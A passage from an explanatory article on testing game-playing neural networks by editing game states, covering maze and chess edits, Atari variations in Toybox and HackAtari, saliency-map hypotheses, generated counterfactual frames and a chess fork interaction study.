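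Whether an edited state is reachable depends on which starting states the game allows. In Sokoban, a solvable arrangement may be impossible to reach from the original start because the player can't pull boxes. But if the game accepts any solvable puzzle as a new level, the researcher can use the edited state as a starting state, which makes it reachable by definition. The same applies to mazes.

### Adding a wall to a maze

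In a maze without loops, exactly one path joins any two squares, not counting paths that double back. Two such paths would form a loop where they separate and meet again. Adding even one wall on the path from the agent to the goal therefore makes the task impossible.

A researcher who closes one passage has to open another to keep the maze solvable. Closing a passage divides the maze into two parts, one containing the agent and the other containing the goal. The new passage must join these parts, because an opening within one part creates a loop and leaves the goal cut off.

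In this example with nine squares, # is a wall and a dot is an open passage. The agent starts on square 7 and the goal is on square 3.

```
original     1-2 closed   3-6 opened   2-5 opened
#######      #######      #######      #######
#1.2.3#      #1#2.3#      #1#2.3#      #1#2.3#
#.#####      #.#####      #.###.#      #.#.###
#4#5.6#      #4#5.6#      #4#5.6#      #4#5.6#
#.###.#      #.###.#      #.###.#      #.###.#
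#7.8.9#      #7.8.9#      #7.8.9#      #7.8.9#
#######      #######      #######      #######
```

In the original maze, the path is 7-4-1-2-3, which takes four steps. Closing the passage between 1 and 2 cuts squares 2 and 3 off from the rest of the maze. In the last two mazes, that passage stays closed and a new one reconnects the maze. Opening 3-6 makes the path 7-8-9-6-3, which also takes four steps. Opening 2-5 instead makes it 7-8-9-6-5-2-3, which takes six. Opening 4-5 would not reconnect the maze, because both squares are in the agent's part.

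In any rectangular maze with at least two rows and two columns, the researcher can reconnect the two parts by opening another passage. The closed passage lies between two squares of a two-by-two block, whose four squares form a ring. If the ring crosses from one part to the other at the closed passage, it must cross back somewhere else, and the researcher can open a passage there.

The smallest wall edit that keeps such a maze connected thus changes two places. Mini and colleagues describe their maze layouts as 25 by 25 grids in which each entry is either wall or open, so this edit would change two of the 625 entries. But the effect on the route is much larger. In the example, the correct first move changes from up to right in both repaired mazes, and squares 1 and 4 become a dead end. A researcher who compared the original with the six-step maze would change both the path length and the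 correct first move.

The two repaired mazes make a better minimal pair. The agent and the goal are in the same places in both, and the correct first move is to the right, but the path takes four steps in one and six in the other. A five-step version is impossible. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every step changes the colour of the agent's square, so any two paths between the same squares differ by an even number of steps.

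### When the agent also receives the past

An edited state can meet all the requirements so far and still contradict the game history in the agent's input. The original version of Leela's network receives the current position and the seven before it. According to Sandmann and colleagues, 91 of its 112 input grids describe the earlier positions. If the researcher edits only the current board, those 91 grids show a game that couldn't have led to it.

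Jenner and colleagues tried several ways of filling in the history. The choice usually made little difference to the network's output, but sometimes it changed the output a lot, for reasons they couldn't identify. In those cases, a researcher who edits both a piece and the history can't tell which edit caused the effect.

| What to do about the past | Cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the history of the unedited state | No legal move leads from the last recorded board to the edited one |
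| Fill it with zeros | The earlier boards are empty, which never happens in a game |
| Repeat the current board | Nothing has moved for seven turns, which is also impossible |
| Invent a legal history | It takes more work, and the moves may make no sense |
| Make the same edit on all eight boards | Every recorded move has to remain legal |
| Train the network further until it ignores the past | The researcher is now studying a different network |

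Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned the network (trained it further) to behave the same with or without a history, then left the history out of all their experiments. The new network was as strong as the original, both on their puzzles and in games between the two. However, two networks can play equally well and still work differently inside. Their only evidence that these two work alike is an informal observation that some components they had already interpreted still seemed to do the same job. This is enough to justify using the new network, but findings about it probably, not certainly, apply to the original.

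Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same fine-tuned network as the earlier study because it made edited boards easier to produce. If fine-tuning changed how the network works, both studies would share the error, so their agreement can't rule it out.

Sandmann and colleagues instead used the original network with real histories, which they obtained by downloading and replaying the game behind each puzzle. For their edited boards, they kept the history of the unedited position. They acknowledge that this makes the input slightly unusual, so they repeated the experiment twice, once with every history slot filled with the current board, for both the original and edited positions, and once with the fine-tuned network. They report the same qualitative results each time.

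This is the best evidence that the choice of history didn't decide the results in this experiment. It is an average over thousands of positions, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that the history sometimes matters a lot in a single position. A researcher who draws conclusions from individual positions should run each one with at least two kinds of history and set aside the positions where the answers differ.

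Leaving out the history can also remove information that the rules require. When a pawn advances two squares, an enemy pawn beside it may capture it as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. None of the 112 grids directly records whether this capture is available. The network can infer it only by comparing the current board with the previous one, which is impossible without a history. Researchers can avoid the problem by excluding positions where such a capture is possible.

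Video games raise the same difficulty. Agents for Atari games often receive the last four frames, because one frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. If a researcher moves the ball across the screen in the latest frame, the four frames show a ball moving impossibly fast. The researcher can let the game run until all four frames come from the edited game, but by then other things will have moved too.

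An agent with internal memory is harder still to test, because there are no past frames to redraw. Resetting the memory stops it from contradicting the edited state, but also erases anything the agent needs to remember, such as the cue at the start of a corridor. The cleanest solution is to edit the state before the first step, when there is no past to contradict. To test a later point in the game, the researcher can sometimes make the edit at the start and replay the same actions up to that point, so that the memory builds up in the edited game.

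### Generating edits and filtering them

Finding legal edits by hand is slow, and a person may unconsciously choose the ones that look most convincing. It is better to have a program propose many edits and discard the unsuitable ones:

1. Propose every edit of a few simple kinds.
2. Discard the illegal states, and the unreachable ones where a test exists. Correct the stored information, such as castling rights, the ko point or whose turn it is.
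3. Use a solver or a strong game program to check that the task can still be completed and to find the correct move.
4. Compare a list of other features in the two states, and discard the pair if any of them changed when it shouldn't have.

For the first step, Jenner and colleagues made a single change per edit. They added a pawn of either colour on an empty square, removed a pawn, or moved a piece other than a pawn to an empty square. They report a few hundred candidates in a typical position. For example, a position with ten pawns and ten other pieces has 44 empty squares, so there are 88 ways to add a pawn, 10 ways to remove one and 440 ways to move another piece. That makes 538 candidates before any are ruled out. More than four fifths of them move a piece, so choosing among them at random would mostly test the effect of moving pieces.

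Comparing other features is the hardest step to automate, because the comparison can only include features that someone thought to list. In chess, the list might include the number of pieces, the legal moves and which pieces are under attack. Sandmann and colleagues used the handwritten scoring rules of Stockfish 8, an older chess program, to score properties such as king safety and threats. Their purpose was different, but a researcher could compute the same scores for both positions in a pair to see what else the edit changed.

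Researchers should also report how many states had no suitable edit. Sandmann and colleagues used similar kinds of edits and further filters based on the networks' outputs. They found a suitable edit for 87.6% of the puzzles that the network solved (20,670 of 23,601) and for 86.3% of a set of 8,648 puzzles that it got wrong. About one puzzle in eight therefore dropped out, and these may differ from the rest. If a filter keeps only edits that change the agent's move, the change in move can't also serve as evidence, as with counterfactual states.

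The nine-square maze is small enough to show the whole procedure. It has eight open passages and four closed ones, so there are 32 ways to close one passage and open another. Eight of these cut off the goal, two leave the goal reachable but cut off another part of the maze, and the remaining 22 keep every square connected.

| Effect of the 22 remaining edits | Number |
|---|---|
| The path to the goal stays the same | 14 |
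| The path changes but still takes four steps | 4 |
| The path changes and takes six steps | 3 |
| The path changes and takes eight steps | 1 |

The researcher would test whether path length matters by comparing the four mazes with longer paths to the four whose paths changed but stayed the same length. In all eight, the correct first move is to the right. The 14 edits that don't change the path are controls, since they also close one passage and open another.

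## Experiments that edit video games and mazes

Atrey and colleagues edited Breakout and Amidar to test the kind of explanation that researchers had been drawing from saliency maps. They surveyed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. In 40 of those claims, researchers tried to explain the agent's behaviour as well as say what it focused on.

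Two of the three claims with further evidence came from one paper, whose researchers altered what the agent saw. They added a pellet next to a route that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent kept to its old route without eating the pellet. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, which had worked before, and failed to clear the ships. For the third claim, researchers watched a Seaquest agent play several more games and found that it mostly died from running out of oxygen, not from hitting enemies.

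### Three hypotheses from saliency maps

For their own tests, Atrey and colleagues trained an agent on each game with a standard algorithm, A2C. They formed three hypotheses by watching saliency maps of the agents at play, then edited the games in Toybox to test them. They repeated each test with three kinds of map. One measures how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel, and the other two measure how the output changes after blurring small patches or painting over whole objects. They calculated an object's saliency as the average over a box drawn around it.

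The first hypothesis was that the Breakout agent had learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. The researchers slid the wall of bricks sideways, tunnel included, expecting the tunnel's saliency to stay about the same. It weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, and mirroring the whole scene. The saliency around the tunnel still didn't match the original. They concluded that this saliency depends heavily on where the tunnel is on the screen. They describe these results relative to one original frame and don't report how much the results vary between frames.

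Atrey and colleagues also take the result to mean that the agent doesn't aim at every possible tunnel. The experiment doesn't show this, because it recorded no actions, and the tunnel's saliency can differ between two states in which the agent does the same thing. To test aiming, a researcher could start the ball from the same place relative to the tunnel in both versions and count how often it enters the tunnel.

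The second hypothesis was about Amidar, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The game is deterministic, so the agent might have memorised a route and used the score to track its place in it. Atrey and colleagues edited the displayed score in four ways and averaged the results over 50 samples of 1,000 timesteps each. The table also gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the score's saliency, both relative to the unedited game, using the saliency maps made by painting over objects.

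| Edit | Displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | Below 0.001 |
| Random | Jumps to a number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | Below 0.001 |
| Fixed | Stays at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Decremented | Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 every step | 0.119 | Below 0.001 |

The agent's reward changed under all four edits, usually because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual pattern. The saliency maps were therefore little help in predicting which edits would harm the agent. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four correlations is statistically significant, but by their own figures three are. All four are weak, since even the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variance. The evidence is also weaker than the p-values suggest,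 because successive timesteps in a game are not independent.

This is the only one of the three case studies that measured how well the agent played. The displayed digits clearly affected its play, but the reason is less certain. Atrey and colleagues single out the two edits that made the score jump around as the ones that degraded performance. If the agent simply used the score to look up its next action, a fixed score should have been at least as harmful, because the agent would look up the same entry at every step. The sudden jumps may have disrupted the agent's play because the score never behaves that way in training. Making some other number on the screen jump around would have been a useful control.

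The third hypothesis was that the Amidar agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. If so, enemies should be more salient when they are close. Atrey and colleagues first checked this without any edits, in 1,000 frames of one episode. For one of the five enemies, saliency rose as it came closer, with a correlation of −0.275 between saliency and distance. For the other four, the correlation was close to zero or had the wrong sign. (One of these is printed as −0.298, but its p-value of 0.35 would fit −0.03, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.)

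They then moved enemies closer to the player and further away. For the enemy whose correlation had been −0.275, it was now only −0.028 (p = 0.75). Those two values correspond to about 130 edited positions, enough to detect a correlation of −0.275 about nine times in ten. So distance itself probably didn't make this enemy salient. The enemy may have tended to be close to the player in a part of the board where it was salient for some other reason.

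Like the Breakout test, this one measured saliency, not actions. The agent may be good at avoiding enemies even if their saliency is unrelated to their distance from it. To test this, a researcher could put an enemy in the corridor ahead and see whether the agent becomes more likely to turn into another corridor.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and the cheese and recorded where their agents went. Both agents ignored the moved goal but still found their way to where it used to be, so the edit probably hadn't just confused them.

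The result doesn't show what the agents were following instead. It could have been anything that stayed the same throughout training, and testing each possibility requires a separate edit.

| What the agent might be following | Edit that would tell |
|---|---|
| The wall at the end of a CoinRun level, or simply the direction right | Let the agent pass through the wall |
| The corner of the maze, or the corner of the picture | Draw a smaller maze in the lower left of the picture |
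| The corner of the maze, or any step up or to the right | Use mazes where the path to the corner begins by going left or down |

Langosco and colleagues made the first of these edits, and the agent kept going right. The third edit may not need a new experiment. The corridors of a random maze wind, so an agent that only moved up or right would often get stuck in a dead end.

Even if the agent had gone to the cheese in its new place, it might have been responding to any object rather than to cheese in particular, since the cheese is the only object in the maze apart from the mouse. To find out, a researcher would have to add a second object and see which one the agent goes to.

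The success rate after the goal has moved can also mislead. An agent picks up a coin lying on its route whether or not it responds to the coin. This is probably why, in the 2023 CoinRun experiment, the baseline agent got the coin almost as often as the trained one. A more informative test would put the coin on a ledge just off the route and compare the log odds of the agent jumping towards the ledge with and without the coin there.

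The network that Mini and colleagues studied went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, so it seems to have learned to respond to both. "The agent learned the wrong goal" may therefore also be too simple a summary. Moving the cheese once, in one maze, would have suggested that the network responded to only one of them.

### Simplified Atari games

Toybox offers three rewritten games. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, instead edited the memory of the original Atari games as they ran. They had no source code, so they relied on earlier research that had identified what many of the memory cells do. For example, in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting all of them to 0 makes every car black.

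An edit can fail if it changes the wrong memory cell. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle, but the game overwrites cell 50 at every step without using its value. To move the paddle, the researcher has to change cell 21.

The first version of HackAtari had 50 variations of 16 games. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on the original games for 10 million frames with PPO, another standard algorithm, and then tested them on the variations. They also trained new agents on each variation, and had at least three people play both versions after practising on the original. These are some of the average scores:

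| Game and edit | Agent trained on original: original → edited | Agent trained on edited game | People: original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 → −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars one colour | 31.4 → 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 → 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Boxing: player can punch with only one arm | 90.9 → 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
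| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 1,838 → 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 → 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

An agent may do worse in a harder game only because the game is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore concentrated on what they call simplifications, changes after which people keep or improve their scores. HackAtari had grown to more than 224 variations by then. The researchers tested agents trained with six algorithms, including PPO, on 32 variations of 17 games, with 30 episodes for each. Most of the agents had trained for 200 million frames, twenty times as long as those in the first study.

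Performance still fell in most variations, sometimes after a seemingly trivial change. In Breakout, the PPO agent's typical score fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball changed colour, but it was 413 when all the bricks changed colour. The brick edit serves as a control because it changes far more of the screen without lowering the score. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right cut the score of an agent trained with the older DQN algorithm from 4,173 to 475. The same edit lowered the PPO agent's score only from 1,406 to 1,158.

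IMPALA did best of the six algorithms in the edited games, and its scores stayed above expert human level on average. But it too lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games used to compare agents with people. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of the pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, but most still did much worse after changes to how the game works.

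### How people did

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online and kept the results of 128. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played one variation of it for 15. Average scores rose from the original game to the variation in 13 of the 15 games, and the rise was large in 11 of them. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the edit added police cars that chase the player constantly, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the edit changed the maze.

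In the later study, the average Ms. Pac-Man score fell from 997 to 674, whereas in the earlier study people's average score rose from 4,592 to 6,149 in a different maze. That rise may be due to chance, because the spread between players was nearly as large as the averages. It is therefore doubtful that changing the maze makes the game simpler.

In the other games, people clearly coped with the edits, but the comparison with agents favours people in some ways. Everyone played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, and could keep learning while they played, whereas the agents had finished training and could not. A control group that replayed the original game instead of the variation would have shown how much of people's improvement came from practice.

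People also had more room to improve. In the original version of Boxing, the PPO agent beat its opponent by 99 points, close to the maximum, while people lost on average. These differences mean that a rise in people's scores can't be compared directly with a fall in the agent's, though they don't explain why an agent's score collapses when the paddle changes colour.

The choice of measure matters here as well. Blüml and colleagues compare each player with one that presses buttons at random. If $M$ is the player's score and $R$ the random player's, the performance change is

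$$PC=\frac{(M_{\text{edited}}-R_{\text{edited}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

A value of −1 means that the player does no better than random play in the edited game. Comparing with random play corrects for edits that make points easier or harder for everyone to get. In a version of Bowling with the pins moved to the top of the lane, for example, the PPO agent's score rose from 67 to 80, but random play scored 90. The measure doesn't show who plays the edited game better, as Blüml and colleagues acknowledge.

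### The opponent in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The opponent simply moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so in ordinary play its paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that agents came to rely on the opponent's paddle as this guide, and did worse when the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved.

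Saliency maps had not revealed that the agent used the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was. They showed that the paddle influenced the network, but they also highlighted the ball and the agent's own paddle, as one would expect for an agent that plays properly.

The edited version, called Lazy Enemy, breaks the link between paddle and ball. While the ball is travelling towards the agent, HackAtari keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to the position where it last hit the ball. The ball moves exactly as before, so an agent that watches the ball should play as well as ever. But the PPO agent in the later study fell from 18 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21. Random play scores −20.62 in both versions, so the performance change is

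$$\frac{(-15+20.62)-(18+20.62)}{18+20.62}=\frac{5.62-38.62}{38.62}\approx-0.85.$$

In the edited game, the PPO agent lost about 85% of its advantage over random play. People's scores improved from −15.19 to −12.2, a performance change of about +0.55. However, people and the agent played the edited game about equally badly, and the difference between their scores (−12.2 and −15) is well within the uncertainty.

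Some agents learned to rely on the opponent less than others. The IMPALA agent's score fell only from 9 to 6, a loss of about 10%. The score of a PPO agent that saw only the game's objects on a black screen fell from 18 to 12. So an agent can learn to play Pong without depending heavily on the opponent's paddle. Whether it does seems to depend on the training algorithm, the network or the form of the input.

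The result is strong evidence that the PPO agent depends on something about the opponent, but weaker evidence about what. The agent may use the opponent's paddle to find the ball, or its play may change simply because a motionless opponent is unfamiliar. To test this, a researcher could pause an ordinary game and make two copies, moving the opponent's paddle up in one and down in the other in every frame of the agent's input, while leaving the ball where it is. If the agent uses the paddle to find the ball, it should become more likely to move up in the first copy and down in the second. Unfamiliarity alone would give it no reason to change in opposite directions.

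### When a changed game is a new task

Moving the opponent's paddle in a paused game produces a minimal pair. Lazy Enemy instead changes a rule of the game at every step, so the final score combines the effects of thousands of moves. From this score, we can tell that an agent failed, but often not which feature was responsible.

Some variations also remove the agent's usual source of points. In Kangaroo, the player scores by punching monkeys and collecting fruit, as well as by reaching her baby at the top of the screen. Removing the monkeys and coconuts makes the way to the baby safe, yet the agent trained on the original game scored 0. The failure was not specific to training on the original game, since agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on the edited version from the start also scored 0, as did random play. The agents trained on the original had probably earned their points in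 other ways and never been rewarded for reaching the baby. Without the monkeys, there may be too few points along the way for an agent to learn from.

Removing the enemies from Seaquest raises the same problem. The player normally shoots them for points, so the edit removes a source of points as well as a danger. The PPO agent's score fell from 1,836 to 0 once it had nothing to shoot. People's scores rose from 2,626 to 12,192, presumably because they rescued divers instead.

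Training a new agent on the edited game can show whether the edit made the game harder to learn. In Ms. Pac-Man, the original agent scored 2,312 in its own maze but only 456 in a new one. An agent trained in the new maze scored 2,228 there, so the new maze isn't harder to learn, and the original agent's low score reflects what it learned in the old maze. Delfosse and colleagues think the agent had memorised a path instead of learning to navigate. That is plausible, but a different maze moves nearly all the walls at once, so finding out which walls the original agent responds to would take smaller edits, such as closing one passage and opening another.

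In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the same check gave 0, so the original agents' failure there is weak evidence about what they had learned. In Boxing, the edit removes one of the player's arms. An agent trained with one arm scored 82.2, so the game is still winnable, but people also did worse in the edited version. The original agent may have been trying to use an arm it no longer had.

A change that is easy to describe may be possible to make in more than one way, and agents may respond differently to each. Blüml and colleagues stopped all the cars in Freeway in two ways, one of them labelled "edge", presumably because the cars stop at the edge of the screen. The PPO agent scored 39 in the "edge" version, better than its 31 in the original game, but only about 8 in the other. The IMPALA agent scored 11 in the "edge" version and 35 in the other. A researcher who tested only one version could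 conclude that PPO copes with stopped cars and IMPALA doesn't, or the reverse.

A changed game is close to a minimal pair if the agent earns points in the same way as before and the best action in each situation stays the same. Changing the colour of the paddle in Breakout meets both conditions, and Lazy Enemy comes close. In Kangaroo without monkeys, the agent no longer earns points in the same way, and in a new maze the best route is different. Failure in either of these cases is evidence about how well the agent adapts to a new task rather than about its use of one feature.

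### States generated by a network

In all these experiments, a person decided what to edit. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, by Olson and colleagues, a neural network determines the edit. The user picks a frame and an alternative action, and the method generates the edited frame. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots in the original frame. The generated frame has one fewer enemy, and the agent is supposed to move right.

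The method works on the agent's activations. Let $A(s)$ be the 256 activations just before the last layer when the agent sees state $s$, and let $\pi$ be the last layer, which turns them into action probabilities. A second network compresses the activations to 128 numbers with an encoder $E_w$ and restores them with a decoder $D_w$. For an alternative action $a'$, the method looks for the point $z$ in this compressed space that solves

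$$\min_z \; \lVert z-E_w(A(s))\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_a \pi(D_w(z),a)=a'.$$

The method aims to find the smallest change to the compressed activations that makes $a'$ the most likely action. In practice, it solves a looser version of this problem by taking small steps that raise the probability of $a'$.

A generator then draws the new frame from the new action probabilities and a 16-number summary of the original frame. During training, the summary has to leave out information about the agent's action, because otherwise the generator would redraw the original frame without using the action probabilities.

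The generator learns to make pictures with roughly the right pixels, but nothing in this procedure ensures that a picture matches a state the game's rules allow. It could draw half an alien, or leave out a bullet because small objects contribute little to the error. Olson and colleagues had to adjust the training to stop small objects from disappearing. Even a perfect-looking frame is an incomplete game state, because the agent receives the last four frames and the generator draws only one.

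The method checks that the changed activations lead to the new action, but it doesn't require the agent to take that action when it sees the finished picture. Running the agent on the picture would not be a sufficient test either because, as Olson and colleagues point out, an agent may give the new action a high probability in a picture that is obviously fake, or in one with changes too small for a person to see.

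An alternative method was to search 25 million steps of real play for a frame where the agent took the other action, choosing the one whose activations were most similar to those of the original frame. The frames found this way were always real but often not very similar to the original. Editing the game program can produce a state that is both real and similar, if the researcher has access to the program and already knows what to change.

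To test whether their pictures were useful, Olson and colleagues wanted an agent with a known flaw that people could not spot by watching it play. When they hid half the screen during training, the agent played only in the other half, and when they hid the bullets, it spent most of its time under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. They finally hid the player's own ship. The resulting agent scored about as well as a normal one, and people could not tell the two apart by watching them play.

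Non-experts were better at identifying the flawed agent when they saw the generated frames than when they saw real but less similar frames or no explanation. So the generated frames convey something true about the agent, at least in this case. But the test measures how useful the frames are to people overall, and any particular frame could still be inaccurate.

An agent that can't see its own ship is also a good test for state edits, because part of the result is known in advance. If a researcher moves only the ship, the agent's input stays the same, so its action probabilities can't change. If they do change, something in the input must have changed too. The ship's bullets are one likely cause. They start from the ship and travel up the screen, where the agent can see them, so it may be able to infer roughly where the ship is. An edit that moves the ship and its latest bullet together could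 therefore change the agent's action.

A generated picture doesn't provide this certainty, because the generator learns which pictures tend to go with which actions. If its training frames show the ship, and the ship tends to be on one side when the agent moves left, the generator may draw the ship on that side for "move left". Someone looking at the picture would conclude that the agent reacts to its ship, even though the agent cannot see it.

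A researcher can check a generated picture by making the same change in the game. In the missing-enemy example, they could remove that enemy in Toybox's version of Space Invaders, let the game draw the frames and see whether the agent now moves right. Removing other enemies one at a time would show whether the effect is specific to that enemy.

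## Experiments that move or remove pieces in board games

In chess, a researcher can delete one piece, run the network once on the new board and compare each move's probability with its original value. Unlike an Atari score, the result reflects a single decision. It is still hard to interpret, because every chess piece affects what the others can do.

The main example is a series of three posts that David Litman published on the forum LessWrong in 2026. He worked alone, it was his first project of this kind, and the posts were not peer reviewed. However, he reports his controls in detail, including the ones that overturned his first conclusion.

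Litman studied the smallest version of Maia-3, a family of networks that imitate human chess players. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained the networks on Lichess games to predict a person's move, given both players' ratings. The smallest version predicts the actual move 55.4% of the time, and the largest 57.1%. The network doesn't search through future moves. Litman set the rating to 2700, that of a very strong player.

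### A fork taken apart

A fork is a move that attacks two valuable pieces at once. Knights are especially good at forks because they jump in an L shape, two squares in one direction and one to the side, and nothing can block them. If a knight attacks the king and queen together, the opponent has to deal with the check first, and the knight then takes the queen.

Litman collected 500 positions from human games in which a player made such a fork. The knight's move was never a capture, and the opponent could not take the knight straight away. He then removed one or both of the threats while keeping the knight's move the same:

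- **Fork:** the original position, where the move attacks the king and the queen.
- **Check only:** he deleted the enemy queen.
- **Queen attack only:** he moved the enemy king to another square.
- **Neither:** he made both edits.

Moving the king was the harder edit. The new position had to be legal, and the king could not be on a square from which it could capture the knight after the knight's move. That move also could not give check, either directly or by uncovering an attack from a piece behind the knight.

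Maia-3's input contains only the players' ratings and the pieces on the board in the current and seven previous positions, so there are no castling rights to correct when a researcher moves the king. If some previous positions are missing, Maia-3 repeats the earliest one available, so a researcher who supplies a single board gives the network eight copies of it. If this affects all four conditions equally, it shouldn't distort the comparison between them much.

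### Reading a preference from the middle of the network

Litman wanted to know where in the network the preference for the fork arises. Maia-3 keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and passes these lists through eight blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between squares, and a second layer that processes each square separately. Both layers add their results to a running total for each square. A final layer then turns these totals into a logit for every move.

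The logit lens applies this final layer to the running totals partway through the network, skipping the later blocks, to get a provisional logit for every move. Litman did this at 18 points and noted where the knight move's logit first rose above 2.5, a threshold he calls somewhat arbitrary. In most of the forks, this happened just after the attention layer of block 5 (the sixth block, since he counts from zero). The table gives the share of positions in which the preference first appeared there.

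| | Queen stays | Queen deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **King stays** | Fork: about 92% | Check only: about 70% |
| **King moved** | Queen attack only: 32% | Neither: 6% |

The check makes the larger difference, raising the share by 60 percentage points when the queen is there and by 64 when it isn't. The attack on the queen raises it by 22 or 26 points, depending on whether there is also a check. The shares don't measure how strongly the network prefers the move, though. In the positions with only a queen attack, the preference first appeared one attention layer later in another 29% of cases, and those moves may have ended up with logits just as high.

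A move that first passes the threshold in one layer could also drop below it again in the next. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) applied the logit lens to a different chess network and found that move preferences often rise and fall from layer to layer, even though the quality of play improves steadily.

### Is a fork more than a check and a queen attack?

The network might treat a fork as a pattern of its own, or it might simply add up two reasons for playing the move. Because the four conditions include every combination of the two threats, we can tell these apart. Suppose the knight's move has a logit of $b$ when it threatens nothing, a check adds $c$, and an attack on the queen adds $q$. If the two threats simply add up, the four logits are

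$$\text{neither}=b,\quad \text{check only}=b+c,\quad \text{queen attack only}=b+q,\quad \text{fork}=b+c+q.$$

Litman's interaction term measures any departure from this:

$$I=\text{fork}-\text{check only}-\text{queen attack only}+\text{neither}.$$

If the effects of the two threats add, $I=0$. The last term is needed because subtracting both single-threat conditions takes away $b$ twice. For example, suppose the logits are −1 with neither threat, 3 with only the check and 1 with only the queen attack. The fork's logit would then be 5 if the effects added. If it is actually 6.5, then $I=1.5$, which means the two threats together raise the logit by 1.5 more than the sum of their separate effects. A negative $I$ means that the second threat adds less when the first is already there.

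Side effects of the edits cancel out in the interaction $I$ if they are additive. Deleting a queen may change the knight move's logit by some amount $d$ for reasons unrelated to the attack on the queen, and moving the king may similarly change the logit by $k$. The change $d$ occurs in "check only" and "neither", and $k$ occurs in "queen attack only" and "neither", so together they contribute $-d-k+(d+k)=0$ to $I$. They do affect the comparison between any two conditions.

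Litman expected a positive interaction. Forks of this kind are rare but win a queen, so he thought the network would benefit from representing them separately. Instead, $I$ was close to zero at most points in the network and rose to about 1.5 at the end. He concludes that the network mostly represents a fork as a combination of a check and a queen attack.

The evidence for this conclusion is not very strong. Eleven of the 18 readings come before the attention layer where the preference usually appears. If the network has no clear preference for the knight move yet in any of the four conditions, $I$ will be near zero even if the network later treats forks as special. As Litman acknowledges, the network could also hold information about forks in a form the final layer can't read. The logit lens would then miss it.

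The final reading doesn't have this problem, because those are the logits the network uses. If the other moves' logits stay the same, an extra 1.5 on the fork's logit multiplies the odds of playing it by about 4.5. Good play also requires a positive interaction, since a check alone may win nothing and an attacked queen can usually move away, but together they win the queen. Litman isn't sure whether the rise is significant.

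Comparing logits between boards has a further problem. If a network adds 3 to the logit of every move on one board, its probabilities stay the same, but $I$ changes by 3. Using log odds avoids this, but log odds also depend on the other moves, so deleting the queen could lower the log odds of the knight's move just by making some other move better. If $I$ is similar in logits and in log odds, neither problem is likely to explain its value.

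### The same edits with other pieces

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) made similar edits to forks by pawns, bishops, knights and rooks. This time he moved the king to the nearest suitable square and required every edited board to be legal, with the forking piece safe from capture. He wanted to know whether the network relies on deeper layers when it imitates stronger players.

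For each move, he ablated every attention head in turn. A head is one of several parts of an attention layer, each with its own pattern of which squares to take information from. If $m_\ell$ is the total change in the move's logit from ablating the heads in layer $\ell$, ignoring signs, the average depth is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}.$$

When Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the average depth for knight forks increased by 0.86 layers. The increase was 0.40 for check only and 0.34 for queen attack only. The increase for forks was larger than the other two combined, which he considers consistent with the fork being more than the sum of its parts.

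This comparison leaves out the fourth condition, in which neither threat is present. Even quiet moves shifted deeper as the rating rose, so adding the two single-threat figures counts that general shift twice. The paper's fourth edited board can't serve as this condition because the knight still attacks two lesser pieces. The best available substitute is the network's top-ranked move other than the fork, which shifted by 0.29 in the knight positions. That gives a rough interaction of $0.86-0.40-0.34+0.29=0.41$ layers, larger than Litman's comparison suggests.

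But average depths don't add up the way logits might. If the model uses one set of heads for a check and another for a queen attack, the average depth for the fork will lie between the depths for the two threats, not at their sum. A positive interaction in depth is therefore poor evidence of a separate representation of forks, and it doesn't contradict the near-zero interaction in logits.

### What deleting a queen also changes

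A queen is the most valuable piece apart from the king, so deleting it changes who is winning as well as what the knight attacks, and can also change the best move. The network still ranked the knight's move first in only 172 of the 500 positions without the queen.

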